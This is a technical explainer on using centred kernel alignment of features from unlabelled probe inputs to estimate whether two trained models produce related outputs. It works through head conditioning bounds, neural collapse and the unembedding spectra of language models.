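# Estimating Without Labels Whether Two Trained Models Compute Related Outputs: Feature Kernel Alignment on Unlabelled Inputs

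## What is being estimated, and what replaces the missing labels

Feature kernel alignment estimates whether two trained neural networks sort inputs in related ways when there are no labelled examples and the networks do not share a set of labels. The user runs both networks on the same inputs, tabulates for each network the similarity between its internal responses to every pair of inputs, and computes a number between 0 and 1 for how well the two tables match. The arithmetic comes from older research on kernels, which are functions that measure the similarity of two inputs. *Exploiting a Zoo of Checkpoints for Unseen Tasks* (Huang, Qiu and Church, 2021) proposed using feature kernel alignment in place of a comparison of labels.

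The labels need a stand-in because of how people publish models. When Huang and colleagues wrote, the public repository Hugging Face held more than 18,000 checkpoints, or saved copies of trained models. Developers often keep the training data private or process it in ways nobody else can reconstruct, and many checkpoints lack their last layer.

Suppose a wildlife charity downloads two such models for camera-trap photographs. One developer trained the first to name the species, and another trained the second to name the habitat. Both models accept the same photographs, but neither developer released any training data, and both removed the output layer before publishing. The charity wants to know whether the two models group its photographs in related ways. If the models had output layers and a common label set, it could count the photographs they label differently, a quantity called prediction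 disagreement. Without output layers, these models produce no labels. Even if they did, "otter" and "riverbank" would count as a disagreement however often they occurred together.

The charity does have the larger part of each model, the feature extractor. A classifier usually consists of a feature extractor f, which turns an input x into a vector of perhaps several hundred or a few thousand numbers, and a task head h, which turns that vector into a label prediction. The complete model is h(f(x)). The head is often one linear layer (a multiplication by a matrix) followed by a softmax, which converts scores into probabilities. The vector f(x) holds the model's features for x. The charity can compute features from both models for any photographs it chooses, which are called probe inputs. These need no labels and need not come from either model's training data.

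### Comparing pairs of inputs instead of label names

Even if labels were available, two sets of them would be awkward to compare, because someone would have to decide which species corresponds to which habitat. Comparing the labellings on pairs of photographs avoids this decision. Each labelling either puts a pair in the same class or does not, and those results can be compared whatever the classes are called.

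To turn this into arithmetic, write each label as a one-hot vector, which has one position for every class, a 1 in the position of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. The inner product of two one-hot vectors is 1 if the labels are the same and 0 if they differ. The table of these inner products for all pairs of inputs is the Gram matrix. If the vectors for m inputs form the rows of a matrix X, the Gram matrix is K = XXᵀ, with m rows and m columns. For four inputs, the labellings (A,A,B,B) and (A,B,A,B) have these Gram matrices:

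```
(A,A,B,B)        (A,B,A,B)
 1 1 0 0          1 0 1 0
 1 1 0 0          0 1 0 1
 0 0 1 1          1 0 1 0
 0 0 1 1          0 1 0 1
```

The labelling (cat, cat, dog, dog) has the same matrix as (A, A, B, B), because renaming the classes reorders the positions in the one-hot vectors and does not change any inner product.

Kernel alignment (KA) is the cosine similarity between two Gram matrices K and L, each treated as one long vector:

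KA(K, L) = ⟨K, L⟩ / √(⟨K, K⟩ ⟨L, L⟩)

Here ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. Each matrix above contains eight ones, so ⟨K, K⟩ = ⟨L, L⟩ = 8. For (A,A,B,B) against (cat,cat,dog,dog), all eight ones coincide, so KA is 8/8 = 1. For (A,A,B,B) against (A,B,A,B), only the four ones on the diagonal coincide, so KA is 4/8 = 0.5.

That second value looks too high. In (A,B,A,B) each class takes one input from each class of (A,A,B,B), so knowing an input's label in one labelling doesn't help in guessing its label in the other. The 0.5 comes partly from comparing each input with itself, but more inputs would not remove it. If two labellings are unrelated, with class shares p₁, p₂, … in one and q₁, q₂, … in the other, KA is √(Σp² · Σq²). This gives 0.5 when both labellings have two equal classes and 0.82 when both have a 90/10 split.

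Centred kernel alignment (CKA) removes this floor. It is the same cosine, computed after subtracting the mean vector over all inputs from each input's vector. This is equivalent to subtracting the row mean and the column mean from each entry of the Gram matrix, then adding back the mean of the whole matrix. In the four-input case, every 1 becomes ½ and every 0 becomes −½. The two centred matrices have the same sign in eight entries and opposite signs in the other eight, so the products of their entries sum to 0 and CKA is 0. For (A,A,B,B) against (cat,cat,dog,dog), it stays at 1.

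Related labellings can also score below 1. For example, (spaniel,terrier,cat,cat) is a finer version of (dog,dog,cat,cat), so its labels always determine the coarser ones. KA is 6/√48, about 0.87, and CKA is about 0.83. Both are below 1 because only the finer labelling separates the two dogs. The score is symmetric, so a user cannot tell from it alone which labelling is finer.

### Three alignments that are easy to confuse

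The formula works with any two sets of vectors for the same inputs, not only one-hot vectors. One set can have 768 numbers per input and the other 2,048, because both Gram matrices have one row and one column per input. It therefore yields three different quantities, depending on which vectors are used.

| Quantity | Vectors that enter the Gram matrices | What the user must have |
|---|---|---|
| Label alignment | One-hot true labels for the two tasks | Both sets of labels for the same inputs |
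| Prediction alignment | Outputs of the two models | Both models, including their heads |
| Feature alignment | Features of the two models | Both models; the heads may be missing |

The charity is asking about what two models do, so it needs prediction alignment. Huang and colleagues wanted label alignment because they were studying how tasks relate and treated each model as evidence about its task. The two alignments can differ a lot when a model is inaccurate. If the species model regularly labels otters as beavers, its predictions will align with the habitat labels differently than the true species labels would.

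Only feature alignment can be computed in either case. Using it to estimate label alignment takes two steps, replacing labels with predictions and then predictions with features. Huang and colleagues justify the first step by arguing that a good model's predictions are close to the true labels. They justify the second by arguing that many heads are well-conditioned, meaning that they apply nearly the same scaling to every direction in which the features vary. Estimating prediction alignment takes only the second step, which is also harder to check when the heads are missing.

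### Where the measure comes from

*On Kernel-Target Alignment* (Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues, 2001) introduced kernel alignment to check before training whether a kernel suits a task, not to compare two trained models. Kernel-based learning algorithms work from a table of similarities between examples, called the Gram matrix, and their success depends on whether the chosen similarity suits the task. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the ideal kernel gives +1 to every pair from the same class and −1 to every other pair. Alignment is the cosine between the Gram matrix of the actual kernel and that of the ideal one. Cristianini and colleagues suggested thinking of kernels as experts who give opinions on whether two points belong to the same class, so the correlation between two experts indicates how similar they are. This description also fits the comparison of two neural networks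 rather well, with the networks as the experts.

This original version had no centring. In *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment*, Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2012) showed why centring matters with an example in which all the data sit at two points, one for each class, so that a straight line separates the classes perfectly. Centred alignment between a simple linear kernel and the labels is 1 for any mixture of the two classes. Uncentred alignment is only about 0.71 when the classes are the same size, and it rises towards 1 as one class comes to dominate. They also measured, on five data sets, how well each version tracked the accuracy of classifiers and regression models built from various kernels. On the Splice data set, the correlation with accuracy was 0.95 for centred alignment and −0.45 for uncentred. On two of the others, German and Spambase, the correlations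 for the two versions differed by less than 0.01. Leaving out centring is therefore often harmless, but users can't rely on that. Cortes and colleagues also reported that earlier proofs linking high uncentred alignment to good classifiers were wrong, and proved similar results for the centred version.

In both of these works, one of the two matrices came from labels. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) computed both matrices from features. They wanted to know whether networks with different random starting points or widths learn similar internal representations, and which of their layers correspond. They found that CKA matched layers in cases where earlier measures failed. They also noted that CKA with plain inner products is the same as two older statistics, the RV coefficient and Tucker's congruence coefficient.

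Their analysis also explains what a score of 0 means. If X and Y hold the centred features of the two models, with one row per input, then ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ equals the sum of the squared inner products between every column of X and every column of Y. This sum cannot be negative, and it is 0 only if no feature of one model has any linear correlation, over the probe inputs, with any feature of the other. Kornblith and colleagues showed that rotating either model's features, or multiplying them all by one constant, leaves the score unchanged. Stretching some directions more than others does change it. They wanted this sensitivity because the directions in which features vary most tend to be similar across networks. It complicates the present use, since a head may also stretch directions unequally.

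Huang and colleagues described the aim of the 2019 work, understanding the similarity of representations, as open-ended. They gave the calculation a definite target by using feature alignment to approximate the alignment of the labels that the two models had been trained to predict. They left the features uncentred, so the floor described above applies. Their printed formula also lacks the square root in the denominator, so anyone who programs it literally will get 1/8 instead of 1 for the (A,A,B,B) and (cat,cat,dog,dog) example. They clearly intended the root, since they describe the measure as a cosine similarity and report a score of 1 for every model compared with itself. *Task Priors* (2025), which evaluates features over many possible labellings at once, uses "kernel alignment" for the numerator alone, written as the trace of the product of the two matrices.

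### Why not another measure of task relatedness

Researchers had already proposed several ways to measure how related two tasks are, mostly to predict transfer, which is how well a model trained for one task will serve as the starting point for another. Huang and colleagues considered the main ones and rejected each because of its requirements.

The most direct way to measure whether two tasks are related is to test how well features learned for one transfer to the other. *Taskonomy* (Zamir, Sax and colleagues, 2018) trained a network for each of 26 vision tasks, froze its feature extractor, and trained a small additional network to predict the answers to another task from those features, repeating this for all feasible pairs. It used 4 million indoor images, each annotated for every task, and had to normalise the results because errors on different tasks come in different units. This method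 needs labels, so it can't be used on two downloaded models whose labels are missing.

*Task2Vec* (Achille, Maji and colleagues, 2019) avoids training on every pair. It describes a task by the network parameters that matter most for it, measured with the Fisher information matrix, which summarises how strongly the outputs respond to small changes in each parameter. Matrices from different networks are not comparable, so the method uses one fixed "probe network" and fits a new output layer on top of it for each labelled data set. Huang and colleagues objected that the method assumes the models have the same configuration. A further difficulty for the charity is that the basic procedure describes data sets and never runs the two models being compared.

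True labels are not always necessary. In *Can We Characterize Tasks Without Labels or Features?*, Wallace, Wu and Hariharan (2021) replaced them with the guesses of a general-purpose classifier and used the result to choose a pretrained model for each of 50 species-recognition tasks. On average, the chosen models made 10.0% more errors than the best available choice, compared with 8.9% more for those chosen using true labels. Their method still needs images from each task, and it describes the images rather than the models.

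Attribution maps, which show which pixels of an image most affect a network's features, come closest to meeting the charity's conditions. *Deep Model Transferability from Attribution Maps* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2019) compared the maps that different networks produce for the same unlabelled images. About 1,000 images were enough, the architectures could differ, and 20 models took about 20 hours on one graphics processor, compared with thousands of hours for Taskonomy. But each map requires a backward pass through the network, which takes more computation than a forward pass and is impossible if the owner offers access only to outputs or features. The maps must also cover the same input elements, which works for pixels but often not for text, because two language models may split the same sentence into different pieces.

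*LEEP* (Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues, 2020) needs no training and no backward pass. It runs a source model once over a labelled target data set, records how the predicted labels correspond to the true ones, and calculates how well the target labels could be guessed from the source model's predictions alone. This is similar to label alignment, and Huang and colleagues credit LEEP with the idea of measuring dependence between two sets of outputs. However, it requires the head of one model and the labels of the other task, and the charity has neither. Nguyen and colleagues also argue that a measure of transfer should be asymmetric, since going from a hard task to an easy one differs from the reverse. Kernel alignment is symmetric, so it cannot capture that difference. This matters little when judging whether two models' outputs are related, but it is a reason not to read the score as a forecast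 of transfer in a particular direction.

The earlier method of Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, used features alone. They took 20 of the Taskonomy models and 500 images, tabulated how dissimilar each model's features were for every pair of images, and compared the tables by rank correlation. The models fell into sensible groups of two-dimensional, three-dimensional and semantic tasks. Over the 17 tasks for which they had Taskonomy's own figures, the two sets of similarity scores had a correlation of 0.62. When they used the task labels in place of the features, most of the similarities were low, and the tasks clustered by label format instead of task type. Features and labels for the same tasks, compared in the same way, can therefore lead to different conclusions about which tasks are related. Many of these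 labels were whole images, such as depth maps, so the result does not carry over directly to classifiers with one-hot labels.

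## When feature alignment equals prediction alignment

The first step from labels to features assumes that the models are accurate. The second assumes that their heads are well-conditioned, meaning that they stretch all feature directions by similar amounts. Either assumption can hold without the other. For example, an accurate model may have a head that stretches some directions fifty times more than others.

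### How accurate the models must be

The first step matters to someone studying the tasks themselves, but not to the charity. The step is safe in the limit of perfect accuracy. Le, Peng and colleagues (2025) prove in *POUR* that when one set of centred vectors converges to another, the CKA between the two sets converges as well.

Short of that limit, errors reduce prediction alignment more than the error rate might suggest. Suppose a task has k equally common classes, and a model errs on a share e of the inputs, choosing each wrong class equally often. The CKA between its predictions and the true labels is t², where t = 1 − ek/(k − 1). For 30 classes and 90% accuracy, this is 0.80. Suppose a second model has the same accuracy and number of classes, and its errors are independent of the first model's given the true labels. Prediction alignment is then the label alignment multiplied by both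 models' t² values, a factor of about 0.65. At 98% accuracy, the factor is 0.92. The reduction is smaller if the two models confuse the same inputs in corresponding ways, but 90% accuracy alone does not justify treating the two alignments as equal.

The relevant accuracy is the models' accuracy on the probe inputs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes the probe inputs and all the models' training inputs come from the same distribution. A species model that is 98% accurate on its developer's test photographs may do much worse on the charity's photographs.

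### The linear case

The second step has a short proof for heads that consist of one matrix. Let F hold the features of the probe inputs, one row per input, and let M be the head, with one row per class. The head's scores before the softmax, called logits, are Z = FMᵀ, and their Gram matrix is

ZZᵀ = F MᵀM Fᵀ

If MᵀM = sI for some positive number s, where I is the identity matrix, then ZZᵀ = s FFᵀ. The logit Gram matrix is the feature Gram matrix multiplied by a positive constant, which does not affect a cosine. So if M₁ᵀM₁ = s₁I and M₂ᵀM₂ = s₂I, then

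KA(Z₁, Z₂) = KA(F₁, F₂)

The two models may have different constants, numbers of classes and numbers of features. Geometrically, each head rotates its model's features into logit space and scales them by the same factor in every direction.

Most real heads also add a bias, a fixed number for each class. The bias adds the same vector to the logits of every input, which changes their inner products and breaks the equality. Subtracting the mean logit vector removes the bias, and because the head is linear, the centred logits are M applied to the centred features. The proof therefore works for CKA with any biases, whereas the uncentred version that Huang and colleagues use needs biases of zero. From here on, F stands for centred features.

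The remaining question is whether real heads satisfy MᵀM = sI, even roughly. Huang and colleagues claim that many do and cite two papers in support, but neither paper examines a task head.

The first is about recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and apply the same matrix to their internal state each time. If that matrix stretches or shrinks some directions, the training signal grows or fades exponentially over a long sequence. In *On orthogonality and learning recurrent networks with long term dependencies*, Vorontsov, Trabelsi and colleagues (2017) kept every stretching factor of this matrix between 1 − m and 1 + m and varied the margin m. Widening the margin usually sped up learning. On a task that required adding two numbers seen up to 1,000 steps apart, networks with no margin (m = 0) and networks with no constraint both failed to start learning within 2,000 passes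 through the data. The researchers concluded that forcing the matrix to stretch all directions equally can slow training and harm performance.

In the second paper, *Can We Gain More from Orthogonality Regularizations in Training Deep CNNs?*, Bansal, Chen and Wang (2018) trained image networks with a penalty that pushes WᵀW towards the identity for the matrices W between hidden layers. Accuracy rose, by 2.31% in one case on the CIFAR-100 image set. But the benefit came early in training and faded or slightly reversed towards the end, so they reduced the penalty in stages and removed it after 120 epochs (passes through the training data). They also cite earlier work that found evenness is easily lost once training starts unless something maintains it. Both papers show that developers can impose good conditioning on hidden layers, which is, if anything, a reason to doubt that ordinary training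 produces it in heads.

### The rank obstacle

Bansal and colleagues also point out that many matrices cannot meet the condition. If W has fewer rows than columns, WᵀW cannot be close to the identity matrix, because WᵀW has rank at most the number of rows, while the identity has full rank.

Most classifier heads have fewer outputs than features. In their image experiment, Huang and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-50 networks, each to sort images into 30 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100. A ResNet-50 computes 2,048 features, so the head has 30 rows and 2,048 columns, and MᵀM is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix with rank at most 30. The features can therefore change in at least 2,018 independent directions without changing any logit. No such head can satisfy MᵀM = sI, however it is trained.

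The proof needs less than that, however. It uses only the product F MᵀM Fᵀ, so it makes no difference how M treats directions in which the features never vary. Suppose the centred features span a subspace of r dimensions, and let the columns of U be perpendicular unit vectors that span it. The condition becomes

UᵀMᵀMU = sI

where I now has only r rows. A 30-class head can satisfy this if the features of the probe inputs vary in no more than 30 directions. A few thousand ordinary inputs could make them vary in all 2,048. Whether they do depends on how training has arranged the features, which neural collapse, discussed below, partly answers.

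Language models do not face this obstacle, because their heads score tokens (words or pieces of words) and the vocabulary is much larger than the number of features. The head of Pythia-1B, for example, has 50,304 rows and 2,048 columns. The condition can therefore hold over the whole feature space, but only measurement can show whether it does.

### How far an uneven head can move the score

No head satisfies the condition exactly, so a user needs to know how much distortion a given amount of unevenness can cause. Huang and colleagues give no bound, so we derive one below.

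Within the subspace that the features span, choose perpendicular axes along which the head acts separately. These are the eigenvectors of UᵀMᵀMU. Let aᵢ be the eigenvalue for axis i, which is the square of the head's stretching factor along it. Write the features in these axes and let C = FᵀF, so that Cᵢⱼ is the inner product, over the probe inputs, of the features along axes i and j. The three quantities in the cosine between the feature and logit Gram matrices are then sums over all pairs of axes:

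```
⟨FFᵀ, ZZᵀ⟩ = Σ Cᵢⱼ² (aᵢ + aⱼ)/2
⟨FFᵀ, FFᵀ⟩ = Σ Cᵢⱼ²
⟨ZZᵀ, ZZᵀ⟩ = Σ Cᵢⱼ² aᵢaⱼ
```

The cosine is the first sum divided by the square root of the product of the other two:

cos = Σ Cᵢⱼ²(aᵢ + aⱼ)/2 / √( Σ Cᵢⱼ² · Σ Cᵢⱼ² aᵢaⱼ )

If every aᵢ is the same, this equals 1, as the linear proof requires. Otherwise, let a₋ and a₊ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues. The condition number c is the ratio of the largest stretching factor to the smallest, so c² = a₊/a₋. Any two eigenvalues satisfy

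aᵢaⱼ + a₋a₊ ≤ (a₋ + a₊)(aᵢ + aⱼ)/2

because the right side minus the left is linear in each of aᵢ and aⱼ and is never negative when both sit at an end of their range. Average this inequality over all pairs, with weights proportional to Cᵢⱼ². Call the average of aᵢaⱼ P and the average of (aᵢ + aⱼ)/2 Q. The result is P + a₋a₊ ≤ (a₋ + a₊)Q. The left side is at least 2√(P a₋a₊), since the sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product. Rearranging gives

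cos = Q/√P ≥ 2√(a₋a₊)/(a₋ + a₊) = 2c/(1 + c²)

The table lists this bound next to a less extreme case, in which the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance along many axes, and the stretching factors are spread evenly between 1 and c.

| Condition number c | Lowest possible cosine | Corresponding angle | Cosine with evenly spread factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0° | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.984 | 10.4° | 0.995 |
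| 2 | 0.8 | 36.9° | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 53.1° | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.198 | 78.6° | 0.78 |

The lowest values are attainable. For example, suppose two uncorrelated axes have sums of squares of 1 and 0.5 over the probe inputs, and the head stretches the second axis twice as much as the first. The sums of squares of the logits are then 1 and 2, and the cosine between (1, 0.5) and (1, 2) is 0.8. This worst case requires all the variation to lie along the most and least stretched axes, in a particular proportion. When the variation is spread over axes with intermediate stretch factors, the cosine falls much less.

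If a head discards some variation completely, its condition number is infinite and the bound falls to 0, but the exact formula is still informative. Suppose the head stretches some axes equally and discards the others, and the features along the two groups are uncorrelated. Let S be the sum of Cᵢⱼ² over the axes the head uses, and N the sum over the axes it discards, which carry the nuisance variation. Then the cosine is √(S/(S + N)).

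Because the variances are squared, nuisance variation lowers the cosine much more when it is concentrated in a few directions than when it is spread over many. For example, a 30-class head might use 29 feature directions, each with variance 1, and ignore the other 2,019, each with variance 0.01. The ignored directions hold 41% of the total variance, but the cosine is still 0.997. If the same 41% lay in a single direction, such as the brightness of the photograph, the cosine would be 0.26.

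### Two heads at once

So far we have compared one model's features with its own logits. The score compares two models, and each model's head adds its own distortion. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between two Gram matrices. If a model's head has condition number c, the angle between its feature and logit Gram matrices is at most arccos(2c/(1 + c²)). By the triangle inequality for angles, the angle between the two models' logit Gram matrices differs from the angle between their feature Gram matrices by at most the sum of the two models' feature-to-logit angles.

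Suppose the charity measures a feature alignment of 0.9, which is an angle of 25.8°. If both heads have a condition number of 1.2, each can turn its matrix by up to 10.4°. The angle between the logit matrices is then between 5.1° and 46.6°, so their alignment is between 0.69 and 0.996. If both condition numbers are 2, each head can turn its matrix by up to 36.9°. The range of angles then includes 0° and extends past 90°, so the bound doesn't constrain the alignment. The lower limit on the alignment already reaches 0 when both condition numbers are about 1.8.

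A condition number of 1.2 is a strict requirement. In the recurrent networks of Vorontsov and colleagues, guaranteeing it would take a margin of about 0.09 throughout training. Anyone who has the heads needed to calculate c can also compute prediction alignment directly, so they don't need the bound. The bound is useful for showing how well-conditioned the heads must be before a feature score guarantees anything about predictions. It describes the worst case, and averaging over many possible heads gives a milder result.

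### What softmax and argmax add

The proof and the bound apply only to the logits. Models usually pass these through a softmax, or through an argmax, which picks the class with the largest logit. Both operations discard information that the logit Gram matrix contains.

Adding the same amount to every logit does not change the softmax output. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about pouring milk, where "cup" and "glass" are both likely next words. Raising both logits equally leaves the choice between them unchanged, while a much smaller change in their difference can reverse it. A head may therefore stretch a direction strongly without affecting the prediction, if movement along that direction shifts every logit by the same amount. Subtracting the mean of M's rows from each row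 before calculating the condition number keeps such directions from distorting it. This lowers the largest possible rank of a 30-class head from 30 to 29.

The softmax also gives different weights to different logits. Xu compares two measures of a small change in the logits. One is the squared distance they move after removing the shared part, and the other is the KL divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities shift as a result. Both are sums over pairs of classes of the squared change in the difference between their logits, but the distance weights every pair equally, while the divergence weights each pair by the product of its two probabilities. If "cup" and "glass" each have probability one half, raising one logit and lowering the other by a small amount ε gives a divergence of ε²/2. The same change to the logits of two very improbable words gives a divergence close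 to zero.

How much a head followed by a softmax stretches the features therefore varies from input to input, so no single condition number describes it. If the predicted probabilities are nearly uniform for every input, all pairs have about the same weight. The softmax is then close to a linear map, and the proof carries over from logits to probabilities. If the predictions are confident, large differences between logits almost disappear in the probabilities. With two classes, doubling the gap between the logits from 5 to 10 raises the leading probability only from 0.993 to 0.99995.

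Two models can meet every condition so far and still group the inputs differently in their predictions, because argmax keeps only which logit is largest. Suppose both models map six inputs to the same six points, evenly spaced around a circle. Each model has a three-class head whose rows are vectors of equal length at 120° to one another, so MᵀM is a multiple of the identity and there is no shared shift. The second head is rotated by 60° relative to the first. Feature alignment and logit alignment are both exactly 1, but the first model labels the inputs (a,a,b,b,c,c) and the second labels them (q,r,r,p,p,q). Each class of one model splits evenly between two classes of the other, so the CKA between the labellings is 0.25.

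The problem in this example is that the features fill the circle evenly, so each head's boundaries can lie anywhere. If the features formed three tight clusters, one in the direction of each row of the head, they would already show how the head divides the inputs.

### Neural collapse

Training can produce such clusters. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained image classifiers for 300 or 350 epochs, continuing long after the training error had effectively vanished. They used three families of architecture and seven data sets with the same number of training examples in each class. The features of each class shrank towards their mean. The class means, measured from their common centre, moved towards equal lengths and the widest possible equal angles between them. The rows of the head lined up with the class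 means, and the predicted class became the one whose mean was nearest to the input's features.

Neural collapse makes feature alignment equal to label alignment without any separate assumption about the head. With k classes, the centred class means have inner products proportional to 1 for a class with itself and −1/(k − 1) for two different classes. One-hot label vectors, after subtracting 1/k from every position, have inner products of 1 − 1/k and −1/k, which are in the same ratio. So when a model's features sit exactly at its class means, their centred Gram matrix is a multiple of the labels' centred Gram matrix. If this holds for both models on the same inputs, the CKA of their features equals the CKA of their labels. It also equals the CKA of their predicted labels, since each model assigns an input to the nearest class mean.

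Equal class sizes matter in the training set but not in the probe set. The collapsed Gram matrix differs from the one-hot Gram matrix only by a scale factor and a constant subtracted from every entry, and centring removes that constant whatever mixture of classes the probe set contains. Without centring, the position of the common centre also affects the score, so the equality is no longer exact for uncentred KA.

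Collapse also removes the rank obstacle. Mixon, Parshall and Pi (2020), in *Neural collapse with unconstrained features*, analysed a simplified model in which training adjusts the features of each training example directly, as though they were free variables. Gradient descent from a small starting point led to heads with

MMᵀ = √N (I − 11ᵀ/k)

where N is the number of training examples per class and 11ᵀ is a table of ones. Such a head has k − 1 equal stretching factors, and the one direction missing from its logits is the shared shift that the softmax ignores. The collapsed features of a 30-class model vary in exactly the 29 directions that the head stretches equally, so its condition number over those directions is 1. The other 2,019 directions no longer matter, because the features do not vary in them.

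*Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) proves that ordinary training can produce neural collapse in some many-layered networks. These networks end in at least two linear layers and are trained with a squared error and a penalty on large weights. The proof depends on the last weight matrix being well-conditioned. If the outputs also match the labels, any remaining variation within a class must lie in directions that this matrix ignores. The weight penalty pushes the matrix into balance with the linear layer before it, which confines the features to directions that the matrix does use.

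Their result also shows why a single linear head is less favourable. In the ideal case of perfect balance, a stack of L linear layers with an overall condition number of 10 has a last layer whose condition number is at most the L-th root of 10. This limit is about 3.2 for two layers and 1.26 for ten, giving cosines of at least 0.57 and 0.97 in the bound above. With one layer, the condition number stays at 10. In experiments on the MNIST and CIFAR image sets, Jacot and colleagues also found the even arrangement of class means more pronounced in deeper linear stacks.

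### Why unfamiliar inputs need not collapse

The evidence for collapse concerns both the head's weights and the features of particular inputs. The weights do not change after training, so if a head stretches 29 directions equally, it does so for every photograph. Papyan and colleagues found that the rows of the head approach equal lengths and angles in image classifiers trained on balanced classes, which directly supports the part about the weights.

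Papyan and colleagues measured features only on training images, and the model of Mixon and colleagues defines features only for those inputs. Training does not require the features of a photograph of an empty clearing at night to match the class mean of a species. They may fall between several class means, or vary in directions that the head ignores, where they count as nuisance variation and affect the score through S and N as described above. The charity also needs both models to have collapsed on the same photographs, but each developer used different training data. The equal angles in the argument above also assume balanced classes, so the argument does not cover a species model trained mostly on deer. Theorists have studied collapse for unequal classes separately.

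Some evidence suggests that the effect extends to new images of a familiar kind. In *Unveiling the Dynamics of Information Interplay in Supervised Learning*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) compared similarities between the features of test images with similarities between the head's rows for those images' classes, using two measures based on the entropy of the two similarity tables. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the measures moved towards their values under collapse as test accuracy rose. The evidence is weaker because, when they averaged the weights of two CIFAR-10 models, accuracy fell to chance at some mixtures but one of the measures rose, which they could not explain.

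With labels, a user could check for collapse on the probe inputs themselves. Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026) show in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* that the main measures of collapse depend only on the feature Gram matrix and the labels, if a head fitted to the features replaces the trained one. The measure of how much classes have shrunk is the variation within classes divided by the variation between class means. The charity has the Gram matrix but not the labels, so it cannot calculate this ratio.

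### Measured heads of language models

Language models cannot collapse in this form because placing k points at equal distances from one another takes k − 1 dimensions. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would need 49,999 dimensions, and these models have only a few thousand features. Whether feature alignment can substitute for prediction alignment in language models therefore depends on the actual stretching factors of their heads (unembedding matrices).

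In GPT-2, the head maps 768 features to 50,257 logits. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that the head's stretching factors, sorted from largest to smallest, drop sharply to nearly 0 at around the 755th. About a dozen directions therefore have almost no effect on the logits, although a matrix of this shape need not suppress any direction. The model still uses these directions. The same paper identifies neurons that write almost exclusively to them, which lengthens the internal state without directly changing the logits. Any condition number computed over a set of directions that includes them is very large.

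Conditioning can also change during training. *Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) tracks the heads of the Pythia models, a family of language models of different sizes with checkpoints published throughout training. In the small models, the stretching factors steadily became almost equal, then one abruptly became dominant at about the time performance declined. The larger models were more stable and showed no clear trend. Two checkpoints of the same small model can therefore differ greatly in how well their features substitute for their logits.

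Xu made the broadest measurements, covering seven Pythia models, Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models. The stretching factors declined smoothly towards the lower end, and the Qwen models had some near 0. The 5% of directions that the head stretches most held more than 5% of the features' variance, and so did the 5% that it stretches least. This pattern is unfavourable for the bound, whose worst case has all the variation at the two extremes.

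The directions that the head stretches least still matter for predictions. Xu altered the features along the bottom 5% of directions and compared the effect with random changes of the same length. In all ten models, the logits moved less than under the random changes, but the predicted probabilities changed several times as much on average. This happens because the softmax gives more weight to pairs of likely tokens, and the leading candidates for the next token differ along these directions, while the vocabulary as a whole hardly does. The effect varied considerably across documents. Predictions changed more than under random changes in only 47 to 68% of them, depending on the model.

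For such models, logit alignment gives these directions too little weight for their effect on the prediction. Feature alignment weights them by how much the features vary along them, which may be too much or too little. Xu suggests that CKA could miss differences between models that matter for their predictions, but does not test this, so it is still unknown which of the two alignments is closer to the alignment of the predicted probabilities.

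## What the score means when the heads are unknown

The bound in the previous section requires both heads, which the charity does not have. A second justification for feature alignment assumes nothing about those heads. For any target, such as whether a photograph contains water, one can fit a new linear head to each model's features. The outputs of the two new heads will agree to some extent on the probe inputs. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that CKA is this agreement, averaged over a broad class of targets and then normalised.

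### Deriving CKA from fitted readouts

Let X and Y hold the centred features of the two models for m probe inputs, one row per input. A target z is a list of m numbers, for example +1 for each photograph with water and −1 for each of the others. A linear readout is a weight vector w, and its outputs are Xw. Harvey and colleagues choose the w that maximises

(1/m) zᵀXw − ½ wᵀGw

The first term grows as the outputs follow the target more strongly. The second penalises large weights, and the matrix G sets how heavy the penalty is in each direction. At the maximum the gradient is zero, so Gw = (1/m)Xᵀz and w = (1/m)G⁻¹Xᵀz. The outputs are therefore

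Xw = K_X z, where K_X = (1/m) X G⁻¹ Xᵀ

Similarly, the second model's readout v has outputs Yv = K_Y z. For CKA, the penalty is the same in every direction, so G = bI for some b > 0, and K_X is the feature Gram matrix XXᵀ divided by bm. The output for each photograph is then a weighted sum of all the photographs' targets, where each target's weight is proportional to the inner product of that target's photograph's features with the features of the photograph being evaluated.

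The agreement between the two readouts is the inner product of their outputs. Averaging it over targets gives CKA in a few steps:

```
⟨Xw, Yv⟩ = zᵀ K_X K_Y z = Tr(K_X zzᵀ K_Y)
average  = Tr(K_X K_z K_Y),  where K_z is the average of zzᵀ
         = Tr(K_X K_Y),      if K_z = I
CKA      = Tr(K_X K_Y) / √( Tr(K_X²) Tr(K_Y²) )
```

The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. K_z equals I when the entries of z are uncorrelated and have mean 0 and variance 1. Tr(K_X K_Y) equals ⟨K_X, K_Y⟩ in the notation of the first section. Using the same model for both X and Y gives Tr(K_X²), the average squared length of that model's list of outputs. The last line divides by these lengths, which cancels b and m.

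The readout w in this derivation is proportional to Xᵀz, without the correction for the variance of each feature direction that least squares would make. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, a target along it produces outputs 100 times as large. The average therefore depends mostly on targets that the high-variance directions can express.

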